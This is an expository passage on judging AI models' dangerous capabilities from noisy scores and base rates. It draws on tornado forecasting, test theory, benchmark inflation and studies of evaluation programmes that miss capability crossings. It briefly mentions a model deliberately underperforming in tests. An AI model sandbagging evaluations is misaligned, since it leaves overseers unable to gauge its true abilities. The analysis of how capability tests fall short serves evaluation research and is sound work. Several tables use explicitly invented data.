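The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flagged model is positive are the odds before the flag multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). Here the ratio is 0.8/0.1, or 8. A base rate of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, which a flag raises to 8 to 49, a probability of 14%. A base rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, which a flag raises to 8 to 4, or 67%.

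The likelihood ratio for an unflagged model is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. This lowers a 2% chance that the model has the dangerous capability to 0.45%.

| Base rate | Models flagged, of 400 | Flagged models that are positive | Unflagged models that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 46 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 54 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 68 | 47% | 2.4% |
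| 20% | 96 | 67% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 180 | 89% | 18% |

*Invented data.*

When positives are rare, raising specificity increases the predictive value much more than raising sensitivity does. At a base rate of 2%, raising sensitivity from 80% to 100% while keeping specificity at 90% would give a likelihood ratio of 10 and a predictive value of 17%. Keeping sensitivity at 80% and raising specificity from 90% to 99% would give a likelihood ratio of 80 and a predictive value of 62%.

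A flag also doesn't show how far a score is above the cut-off. A model far above the cut-off usually deserves more concern than one just above it, and a builder with enough outcome data could calculate a separate likelihood ratio for each range of scores.

### Finley's tornadoes

The classic warning about judging forecasts of rare events is from 1884. John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had studied tornadoes since 1878, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, and that spring he issued regular forecasts for 18 regions of the country. For each region and period he predicted either that conditions favoured tornadoes or that they did not. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, sets out the combined results:

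| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, but a critic named Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Accuracy is misleading here because it gives every correct answer the same credit, and almost all the correct answers are easy. The base rate was 1.8%, so Finley's accuracy came mostly from correctly forecasting no tornado. But he did have skill, since a tornado followed 28% of his warnings, about 15 times the base rate, and fewer than 1% of his "no tornado" forecasts. His warnings had a likelihood ratio of 21, much better than the invented score's 8.

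The replies to Finley produced several other measures, which Murphy notes later forecasters rediscovered and still use. Gilbert divided the hits by the number of occasions with a warning, a tornado or both, after subtracting the hits expected by chance from each figure, and got 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that had a warning, subtracted the share of occasions without a tornado that had one, and got 0.523. A third measure, by the mathematician Doolittle, gave 0.142. All three give zero to a forecaster whose warnings are unrelated to the weather, but otherwise they differ so much that a reader learns little from one alone. The four counts in the table are more useful, and anyone who publishes the accuracy of an AI score should also publish the same four counts for that score.

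Even correct measures are easy to misread. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research body CAWCR, reports an odds ratio of 45 but misinterprets it as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado warning was a hit rather than a false alarm. Those odds were actually 28 to 72. The odds ratio is the odds of a tornado after a warning divided by the odds after a forecast of no tornado, so it can be large even when most warnings are wrong.

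Finley counted a warning as correct only if somebody reported a funnel cloud in the right region, and he thought his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the ground. Some of his 72 false alarms may therefore have been tornadoes that nobody saw. Similarly, testers may fail to elicit an ability that an AI model has, even in a full evaluation.

### When a valid test loses to no test

Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1950s, when they were using tests to help diagnose and treat patients. Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They thought most tests in the clinical literature were difficult or impossible to judge by this standard.

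At a base rate of 2%, the score classifies 359 of the 400 models correctly, or 90%, whereas declaring every model harmless would be right 98% of the time. The score is valid, since flagged models are about 24 times as likely to be positive as unflagged ones, but it makes 39 false alarms to catch 6 positives. Compared with flagging nothing, each false alarm adds an error and each catch removes one, so the score is more accurate only if it catches more positives than it makes false alarms, which means its positive predictive value must exceed 50%.

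With a likelihood ratio of 8, a flagged model is more likely to be positive than not only if the odds before the flag were above 1 to 8, which is a base rate above 11%. When more than 82% of models are positive, even the unflagged ones are more likely to be positive than not, so declaring every model dangerous gives fewer errors than using the score. Between 11% and 82%, the score is more accurate than declaring every model dangerous or declaring none dangerous.

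This test treats a false alarm and a missed danger as equally bad, which may be reasonable for some diagnoses but is clearly wrong for tornadoes and bioweapons.

### When a flag is worth acting on

Let C_false be the cost of acting against a harmless model, and C_miss the cost of failing to act against a dangerous one. If a model has probability p of being dangerous, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

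p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%. The flagged models, at 14%, are far above it, and the unflagged ones, at 0.45%, are well below. Counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 50, the costs of the regulator's three possible policies are:

| Policy | False alarms | Missed positives | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on no model | 0 | 8 | 400 |
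| Act on all 400 | 392 | 0 | 392 |
| Act on flagged models | 39.2 | 1.6 | 119 |

*Invented data.*

Following the score cuts the cost by about 70%, even though six out of seven flags are wrong and the score is less accurate than never flagging anything. This reasoning goes back to the dispute over Finley's tornado forecasts. Murphy reports that Peirce's short reply included a formula for the average profit per forecast, quite possibly the first for weather. In 1890 Nichols added that people should compare this profit with what they could have achieved from experience and looking at the sky.

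Finley's table shows that his forecasts were better than never warning if a missed tornado was more than 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and better than always warning if it was less than about 117 times as bad. Gilbert's objection is therefore correct about accuracy but does not show that the forecasts were useless, since most people would put the ratio between those limits.

The ratio of 50 is an assumption, and a developer and a regulator will probably disagree about it. C_miss should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If safeguards would stop half the harm, the ratio falls to 25 and the cut-off rises to nearly 4%.

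By the same calculation, the regulator may need only a rough estimate of the base rate. With a ratio of 50 and this score, acting on flagged models is worthwhile at any base rate above 0.25%, and acting on unflagged ones as well is worthwhile above 8.3%. Between these figures, the best policy is to follow the score, so an estimate of 2% could be several times too high or too low without changing any decision. A base rate of 15%, however, would justify treating every model as dangerous until specialists had shown otherwise.

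### Testing, restricting and banning

The loss from acting on a flag depends on the action. A full evaluation takes specialists' time, while banning a harmless model also deprives its users of whatever they would have done with it. Suppose, with new invented figures, that the loss is 1 for an evaluation, 20 for banning a harmless model, and 100 for missing a dangerous one. The cut-off for a ban is then a 20/120, or 17%, chance that the model is dangerous. The loss from an evaluation is the same whatever it finds, so if it made no mistakes, the cut-off for doing one would be 1/100, or 1%. A flagged model with a 14% chance of being dangerous should therefore get an evaluation but not a ban. Similarly, the violence flag that some US courts use before trial may justify supervision at a probability too low to justify detention.

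Real evaluations make mistakes. Suppose this one has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and that its errors are unrelated to the score's. Its likelihood ratio is then 18, so a positive result raises the odds that the model is dangerous from 8:49 to 144:49, a probability of 75%. A negative result lowers the probability to under 2%. The regulator has used 46 evaluations instead of 400 and has grounds to ban a model that tests positive or release one that tests negative.

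The assumption that errors in the score and the evaluation are unrelated can fail. If both rely on the same hacking benchmark and the model has memorised the answers, the second positive result adds little to the first. Evaluators who know why a model was flagged can focus on tests that the score did not include.

An evaluation also can't correct the first stage's misses, because the 1.6 positive models that the score leaves unflagged never reach the specialists. This is another reason to set a lower cut-off for triggering testing than for triggering a ban.

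OpenAI responded to its doubts about Astra by tightening security and planning more testing with government agencies and safety organisations. These steps take little enough effort to be worthwhile even when the probability of dangerous capabilities is modest. OpenAI did not cancel the model, which would have needed much stronger evidence.

### Which models supply the base rate

The discussion so far has taken the base rate as given, but it depends on which cases one counts. Hazen, another participant in the tornado dispute, recognized this in 1887. He distinguished the chance of a tornado on any day of the year from the chance on the 50 or so "special days" when tornadoes were likely. For an AI model, one could calculate the base rate among, for example, all released models, the leading companies' frontier models, or the same developer's earlier models.

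The base rate of dangerous capabilities depends heavily on which models are counted. OpenAI alone has rated at least seven models High or above in cybersecurity, or applied safeguards for that level to them. Seven would be 9% of the 78 model releases covered by Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests of how models and their safeguards behave, and under 3% of the 264 models in Epoch AI's capabilities index. It would be close to zero as a share of all models on public download sites, most of which are small variants of other models. The true shares are higher because these figures leave out other companies' dangerous models.

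The base rate of dangerous capabilities has risen fast among frontier models. In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of stricter protections for models that meet more dangerous thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that all of Anthropic's earlier models had been at Level 2. In June 2025, OpenAI's models were only approaching its High threshold for biology. OpenAI then treated ChatGPT agent as High, and later the reasoning version of GPT-5, according to its GPT-5 system card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability.

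By July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in that family, including the smallest and cheapest, as High in both areas. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. The cheaper Sol also reached Critical in November, according to OpenAI's classifications quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| OpenAI model | Date | High in biology | High in cyber | Critical in cyber | High in AI self-improvement |
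|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For the biology threshold and both cyber thresholds, the share of OpenAI's newest models counted as positive rose from none to all, or nearly all, within about a year. During that period, a score could have helped OpenAI predict whether its next flagship would be positive. The answer was almost always "no" before then and "yes" afterwards. AI self-improvement is in that period now, because GPT-6.2 Astra has reached High and GPT-6.2 Sol has not. A score for High biological capability can no longer distinguish between OpenAI's flagships, though it could still be useful for open-weight models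 and for smaller companies. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, the base rate among the strongest open-weight models may already be climbing.

A "yes" in the table means that OpenAI treats the model as being at that level. In biology, OpenAI has sometimes done this as a precaution, without finding that the model had reached the level, so the table probably overstates how many models specialists would judge positive if they could settle every case. Some of the rise may also reflect companies becoming more cautious. But caution is a weaker explanation in cybersecurity, where OpenAI stated that Astra meets the Critical threshold, not just that it might.

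AI companies do not agree on what counts as a positive case. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared their cyber thresholds in July 2026. OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, and Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds expected harm at severe scale. Anthropic had dropped cyber from its thresholds. One model could therefore count as positive at OpenAI, negative at Google DeepMind and neither at Anthropic, so a single base rate for "frontier models" would mix three different outcomes.

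Using one developer's earlier models as the population for the base rate avoids that problem, and it works well for thresholds that the developer has already crossed. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, found in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that the model was highly capable but showed mixed changes from its predecessors and no distinct step up, so the predecessors' classification was enough to predict the new model's.

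A base rate taken from a developer's own past models works badly for a threshold that none of them has reached. Every OpenAI model before Astra had been below Critical, so in July 2026 this method would have given Astra a base rate near zero, about a month before OpenAI classified it as Critical. The method fails on the first model to reach a threshold, which is the most important one to catch. A better guide for a new threshold is how long it took at earlier thresholds to go from the first model reaching them to all models reaching them, together with how close the latest model came to the new threshold.

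### Matching the base rate to the score

The right population for the base rate also depends on which predictors the score uses. If "frontier models" means models with a lot of training compute, their higher base rate already reflects their high compute. A score that adds a point for high compute counts the same evidence twice. The regulator can either start from the rate among all models and let the score count compute, or start from the frontier rate and leave compute out of the score.

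Sensitivity and specificity change with the population too. Among all 400 models, most negatives are small and easy to recognise, which is why the score can leave 90% of them unflagged. Harmless frontier models are harder to tell from dangerous ones because they also have good benchmark results. Suppose that among frontier models the base rate is 20%, sensitivity rises to 95%, and specificity falls to 60%. The likelihood ratio is then only 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4, and the positive predictive value is 37%, compared with 67% under the original sensitivity and specificity. These figures are also invented, but in general a score tested on a broad mix of models will look worse on a group already narrowed to the strongest.

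### When there are no cases to count

Some outcomes have no positive cases in any population, so no choice of population can give a base rate. Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* that developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. The paper still describes such an attack as a future event and makes nine predictions about how the first one may occur. For harm on this scale, the only available base rates are experts' estimates.

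The most widely reported estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments, for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then asked how that chance would change under thirteen scenarios about AI. The median expert said 1.5% if, in early 2026, AI matched the top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. The median was similar for several other capabilities, and the forecasters' answers were much like the experts'.

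The 0.3% and 1.5% risk figures are both forecasts, not measurements, and the higher one applies only if its condition holds. That condition holds, because the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 could already match a group of top virologists on the test in April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030.

The 0.3% and 1.5% estimates are consistent only if participants thought AI was unlikely to pass the test by early 2026. The 0.3% should be an average, weighted by probability, over futures in which AI passes by then and futures in which it does not. If the risk is 1.5% when AI passes, the probability of passing can be at most 20%, because otherwise those futures alone would push the average above 0.3%. Medians across a group need not follow this rule exactly, but most participants did expect AI to pass the test years later.

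The experts' own estimate of the risk would now be 1.5% if they kept their conditional forecasts after learning the result. But some might decide instead that the test was easier than they had thought, and that passing it means less. Trials in which AI helped people write laboratory procedures but did not help them complete the work give some support to this view. The study can't settle the question because participants were surveyed before they knew the result.

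*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by GovAI, builds a simple model from historical cases and expert judgment. It assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. The summary page, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths. Both are five- to seven-fold increases, close to the fivefold increase in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. The two studies share some methods and probably some experts' assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

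Estimates like these should be used to work out the expected harm from missing a dangerous model. Raising the yearly chance of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how much of the risk safeguards could remove. If AI let half of non-experts make influenza, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about 90% of the added risk, but a developer acting on a flag controls only the first.

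Cyber incidents, by contrast, are common, but the base rate of cyber harm is uncertain too. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion estimate. For biology, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set even a provisional limit on expected harm.

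Nobody knows how far to trust experts on events this rare. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts that experts and proven forecasters made in 2022 with what had happened by mid-2025, on 38 questions. Overall, neither group did better, which is a reason not to prefer one group's estimates. But questions that resolve within three years reveal little about skill at telling a 0.3% risk from a 1.5% one. If no epidemic occurs in 2028, the 0.3% and 1.5% forecasts will have given that outcome probabilities of 99.7% and 98.5%, so it will barely favour one over the other.

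*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes calibration against real outcomes as a key unresolved challenge and notes that different groups of experts disagree. Because specialists are scarce, participants also discussed simulating them with language models, and found it promising that the simulated estimates correlate highly with human ones. But correlation is a weak test of calibration, because a simulated panel whose every estimate was ten times too high would correlate perfectly with an accurate one. If that panel put a true base rate of 1% at 10%, the regulator in the earlier example would act on every model instead of only the flagged ones.

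## Regression to the mean and measurement error

A model's score is more informative than a flag, but a regulator who takes it at face value will usually be wrong in a predictable direction. A model that stands out on a score tends to stand out less on the outcome, because part of what raised its score is unrelated to the outcome. This effect, called regression to the mean, occurs when two measures are imperfectly correlated. Francis Galton named it in 1885, after finding that the children of very tall parents are tall, but on average shorter than their parents. The standard remedy is to adjust extreme scores towards the average. This remedy is disputed for AI models, because tests of dangerous capabilities tend to underestimate those capabilities.

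### From the score to the outcome

Suppose specialists could grade dangerous capability on a continuous scale, and that both the score and this grade are expressed in standard deviations above or below the average model. If the two are related by a straight line, then

expected standing on the outcome = correlation × standing on the score

If the score and the outcome have a correlation of 0.6, models that score two standard deviations above the mean should average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on the outcome. Their individual outcomes scatter around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²), or 0.8.

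Suppose also, as an invented example, that both measures follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution and that the top 2% of models are dangerous. The dangerous level then starts 2.05 standard deviations above average. A model with an expected standing of 1.2 falls 0.85 short of that level, which is 1.07 times the scatter, so its chance of being dangerous is 14%. If the correlation is 0.9, the expected standing is 1.8, the scatter is 0.44, and the chance is 28%.

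| Standard deviations above average on the score | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 6% | 14% | 28% |
| 3 | 11% | 38% | 93% |

*Invented data.*

The figure is only 28% despite the strong correlation because a model two standard deviations up is just short of the top 2%, so even an excellent score would leave it near the line. The stronger correlation helps much more at three standard deviations, and also at one, where it nearly rules out danger. The middle column is the realistic one for a score built only on general benchmarks, if they correlate with the dangerous skill about as well as they did with hacking in the earlier invented example.

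These percentages depend heavily on the normal distribution's thin tails. A handful of positive cases is too few to check whether real capabilities are distributed that way.

### Kelley's formula

One reason for an imperfect correlation is that the score is noisy. In educational testing, a person's "true score" is the average of what they would get on endlessly repeated parallel versions of a test (Wainer, *Kelley's Paradox*, 2000). Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. A measure cannot correlate with an outcome more strongly than the square root of its reliability (*From Prompts to Constructs*, 2025), so a test with a reliability of 0.4 can have a correlation of at most 0.63.

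In the 1920s the psychologist Truman Kelley worked out how far to pull a noisy score back:

estimate = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group mean

The weight on the score is the slope of the best straight line for predicting true scores from observed ones. That slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the observed scores. If errors are uncorrelated with true scores, the covariance equals the variance of the true scores, and the slope is the reliability.

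If a test has a reliability of 0.7 and the average model scores 50 on it, a model that scores 80 has an estimated true score of 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50, or 71. The estimate would be 80 if the test were perfectly reliable and 50 if its scores were pure noise. Mislevy (1993), *Formulas for Bayesian Ability Estimates*, derives the same formula from Bayes' rule and shows that the remaining uncertainty has a variance equal to the variance of the true scores multiplied by one minus the reliability. If true scores have a standard deviation of 15, the remaining standard deviation is 8.2, so the 95% range around 71 runs from about 55 to 87.

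### Which group the score shrinks towards

The average of 50 was for all models. If the model comes from a leading developer, the natural comparison might be with frontier models, whose average is, say, 75. The same score of 80 then shrinks only to 78.5. The group mean plays the same role here as the base rate did for a flag, and the choice of population is just as open.

Reliability also depends on the group. The test in the example has random errors with a standard deviation of 9.8. If the true scores of frontier models vary only half as much as those of models in general, the same errors make up more of the variation in test scores, and reliability falls from 0.7 to 0.37. The estimate is then 76.8. With a capability threshold at 75, the model has a 31% chance of being above it if it is compared with models in general, and a 62% chance if it is compared with frontier models. These figures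 are invented, but two competent analysts could reach opposite conclusions from the same test result in this way, by choosing different groups.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents speed up programs, shows with real data that reliability depends on which agents are compared. It ran eight agents three times each. Their average scores ranged from 12% to 36%, while a single agent's score typically moved by 0.6 to 3.9 points between runs. Based on the published results, the reliability of one run is about 0.9 across all eight agents but only about 0.15 among the three in fifth to seventh place, though an estimate from three agents is very rough.

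Some published figures look like reliabilities but cannot be used in Kelley's formula. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim et al., 2025) reports values between 0.30 and 0.77 for agents on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks. These values measure how consistently one agent solves the same tasks, relative to how much the tasks differ in difficulty, whereas the formula depends on how much the agents differ from each other.

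Shrinking scores towards separate group averages leads to an odd result called Kelley's paradox. *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* (Eriksson and Häggström, 2014) explains that if two people from different groups get equal scores, we should expect their scores to differ on a retest, each moving towards their own group's average. Equal scores often arise because the abler person was unlucky, and the abler person is more likely to come from the stronger group. A regulator using the formula would therefore treat a start-up's AI model as less dangerous than a leading company's model with the same results.

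*Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* (Brennan, 2012) lists as a drawback of the method that a person has as many estimates as groups they belong to. Another drawback is bias against exceptional cases. A model with a true score of 90 would average 90 over many tests, but its shrunken scores would average 78. This is a serious objection for a safety score, which exists to find exceptional models. But the regulator does not know which models those are, and the average true score of all the models that scored 80 is still 71, because most of them scored above their true scores.

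If the formula shrinks every model's score towards the same average with the same reliability, the models stay in the same order. The formula therefore makes no difference to a regulator choosing which models in one group to evaluate first. It matters when the regulator compares a model with a fixed threshold or with models from another group.

### The highest of many scores

Suppose twenty equally capable models would each average 60 on a test, but luck varies individual results with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the twenty scores will be 65.6 on average. Picking the top result selects for luck as well as ability, and the boost from luck grows, on average, with the number of models.

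Some of the luck in a score comes from variation between runs of the same test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested 12 configurations of coding agents, built on three open-weight models, ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the models to always choose their most likely next token did not remove the variation. Testers would need about nine runs of each agent to reliably detect a real 2-point improvement, and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

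The choice of tasks adds more luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this luck inflates the top scores in public rankings. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 173 entries and 500 tasks, they repeatedly ranked the entries on 268 randomly drawn tasks and recorded how far the winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on all 500. They scaled the average down, because scores on 500 tasks vary less than scores on 268, and estimated the inflation at 0.9 points. Correcting for it lowered the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%, and 13 entries were too close to separate with confidence.

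The best score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

Inflation of this size matters for close calls but rarely explains a large margin. Astra's score on the virology questions was 25 points above OpenAI's indicative threshold. For a score like that, the choice of 322 questions adds random variation with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so it does not explain the margin. When a benchmark is long and the models vary widely, the imperfect correlation between the benchmark and the outcome causes much more regression than noise in the benchmark does.

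Developers can also select among their own models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could publish only the results they liked. To test how much this could raise a rating, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same site, but the experiment with identical copies is hard to dispute. Anyone who builds a score from developers' reported results should ask for every result, including those of unreleased variants.

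A retest removes the inflation if the tester uses only the new result. In the invented example, the winner would score 60 on average the second time, and averaging both results would leave half of the inflation. Xu and colleagues did something similar by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. On average, the top-ranked model's first score was off by 2.38 points, and their correction cut this to 0.73. Retesting on new tasks is better than repeating the old ones, because a model that succeeded because it happened to suit certain tasks, or because it remembered the answers, will succeed on them again.

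A safety measure can also look effective on a retest when it has done nothing. Suppose a developer retrains its highest-scoring models to forget dangerous knowledge and then tests them again. If the test has a reliability of 0.7 and the average score is 50, models that scored 80 will score about 71 the second time even if the retraining had no effect. The developer can find out how much of the fall the retraining caused by also retesting similar models that it did not retrain.

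### Why shrinking may mislead for AI

Kelley's formula assumes that the group mean is current and that errors are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. Both assumptions are doubtful for dangerous capabilities.

Capabilities rise over time, so an average of past models is out of date. At the frontier trend of 16.6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the average of models released over the past year would be about 8 points behind the newest ones. In the frontier example, suppose progress has moved the true average for new models from 75 to 85. A score of 80 should then be adjusted up to 81.5. A builder can allow for this by shrinking towards a forecast for the model's release date, although such forecasts fail when progress speeds up or when a model is the first to break a pattern, as Astra was when it reached Critical.

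Weak elicitation is the bigger problem because it pushes scores in one direction. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, measured what happens when testers let models work for longer. They gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly:

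| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

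On two of the five, the usual test scored the models about 12 points too low, several times the run-to-run noise that Bjarnason and colleagues found. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems. The researchers also had data from ten models on 71 hacking challenges, where every model was still improving when it reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On that evidence, hacking scores from shorter tests are lower bounds, and scores from the long tests may be too. Newer models generally made better use of large token budgets, so a test with a fixed budget understates their abilities the most.

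*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, cites a 2024 METR finding that better elicitation changed results on some agent tasks more than moving to a newer model version did. Weak elicitation makes scores understate a model's capabilities, and a model that deliberately underperformed in tests would add to that error.

Measurement error can also push scores up. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right, and allowed up to 999. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when they did not, so some of it came from this feedback. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker sees at once whether an exploit works, but less so for biology. Memorised answers, like those that helped Astra on ExploitBench, also raise scores.

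A builder can handle both kinds of error by correcting for weak elicitation first and then shrinking for noise. Suppose a trial with larger budgets suggests that a new model's score of 80 is 12 points too low, and that the older frontier models' average of 75 is 4 points too low. The corrected scores are 92 and 79, and the estimate is 0.7 × 92 + 0.3 × 79, or about 88, compared with 78.5 without the correction. The 12- and 4-point gaps are invented, but testers could measure real ones by running a few models at very large budgets.

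Leaving scores unshrunk as a precaution makes the estimates too high for models that scored high by luck and doesn't correct the estimates for under-tested ones. It is better to account for the harm of missing a dangerous model by acting at a lower probability, such as the 2% cut-off derived earlier, than by distorting the estimate.

### How a testing programme falls behind

A test that fails to elicit a model's full capabilities understates what that one model can do. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled mathematically what happens to a whole testing programme as AI systems become more dangerous.

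They put danger on a single scale, here from 0 to 10, and assume that each test looks for one level of it. Tests can miss a danger that exists but never report one that does not. The programme's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. How good the tests are at each level is given by a detection rate, r. For a system whose true level is y, the chance that the estimate is no higher than some lower level x is

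P(estimate ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y

This is the chance that every test between x and y fails to register. If the rate is a constant k, this chance simplifies to e^(−k(y − x)), and the estimate is too low by about 1/k on average. A programme with a rate of 2 underestimates danger by about half a level, and one with a rate of 0.5 by about two levels.

Bova and colleagues then let danger rise by one level per time step, past a threshold at level 5, and compare strong and weak programmes. In two of the cases, the detection rate collapses to 0.1 above level 6, as if the evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. Rates of 2 for the strong programme and 0.5 for the weak one reproduce their results:

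| Programme | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when detected (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | close to 0 | 0.5 |
| Weak at every level | just under 10% | 1.5 |
| Strong up to level 6 only | about 10% | just under 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6 only | about 40% | 1.27 |

The last row has a shorter delay than the second only because the average excludes crossings that the programme never detects. If the threshold lies well beyond the good tests, even the strong programme has a more than 80% chance of missing the crossing.

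The opposite arrangement, with poor tests up to level 6 and good ones above it, also fails. The strong programme then detects the crossing about one step later than if it were strong throughout, and evaluators see no rising trend beforehand. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current frontier and harder ones, but they think competition will push developers away from this. In their simulation, early investment keeps the estimates accurate for a while, then spending on new tests falls, and the error grows sharply just after the threshold. Accurate estimates before the threshold would therefore not show that later ones were reliable.

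The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say they could not work out detection rates from real evaluations by the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research. Real dangers also don't fall on one scale. Their model underestimates danger by construction because it assumes tests never give false alarms. If tests can be passed by luck, the highest level that any test detects is the highest of many noisy results, so it will be inflated, like the top score on a leaderboard.

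The direction of the error therefore depends on the kind of test. A model will almost never break into a fully updated browser by luck, so one success should count in full, even after many failed attempts. A model can do well on multiple-choice questions through lucky guesses or remembered answers, so a builder should average several such results, preferably on new questions, and shrink the average.

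## Risk scores in criminal justice

Parole boards and courts have used risk scores for almost a century, and they usually learn within months or a few years whether police have arrested a person again. Yet today's scores predict new arrests only moderately well, and they predict violence least well. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant, can help explain why, because all its weights are public and researchers have tested it repeatedly.

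### From parole tables to the Public Safety Assessment

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men on parole from three Illinois prisons. He compared them on 21 facts, such as their type of offence and work record. A man got one point for each fact that put him in a group that broke parole less often than average. Only 1.5% of the men with 16 points or more broke parole, against 76% of those with two to four points.

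Burgess used unit weights half a century before Dawes explained why they work. But he calculated these percentages on the same men whose records he had used to choose which categories earned points, so the table probably overstates his method's accuracy.

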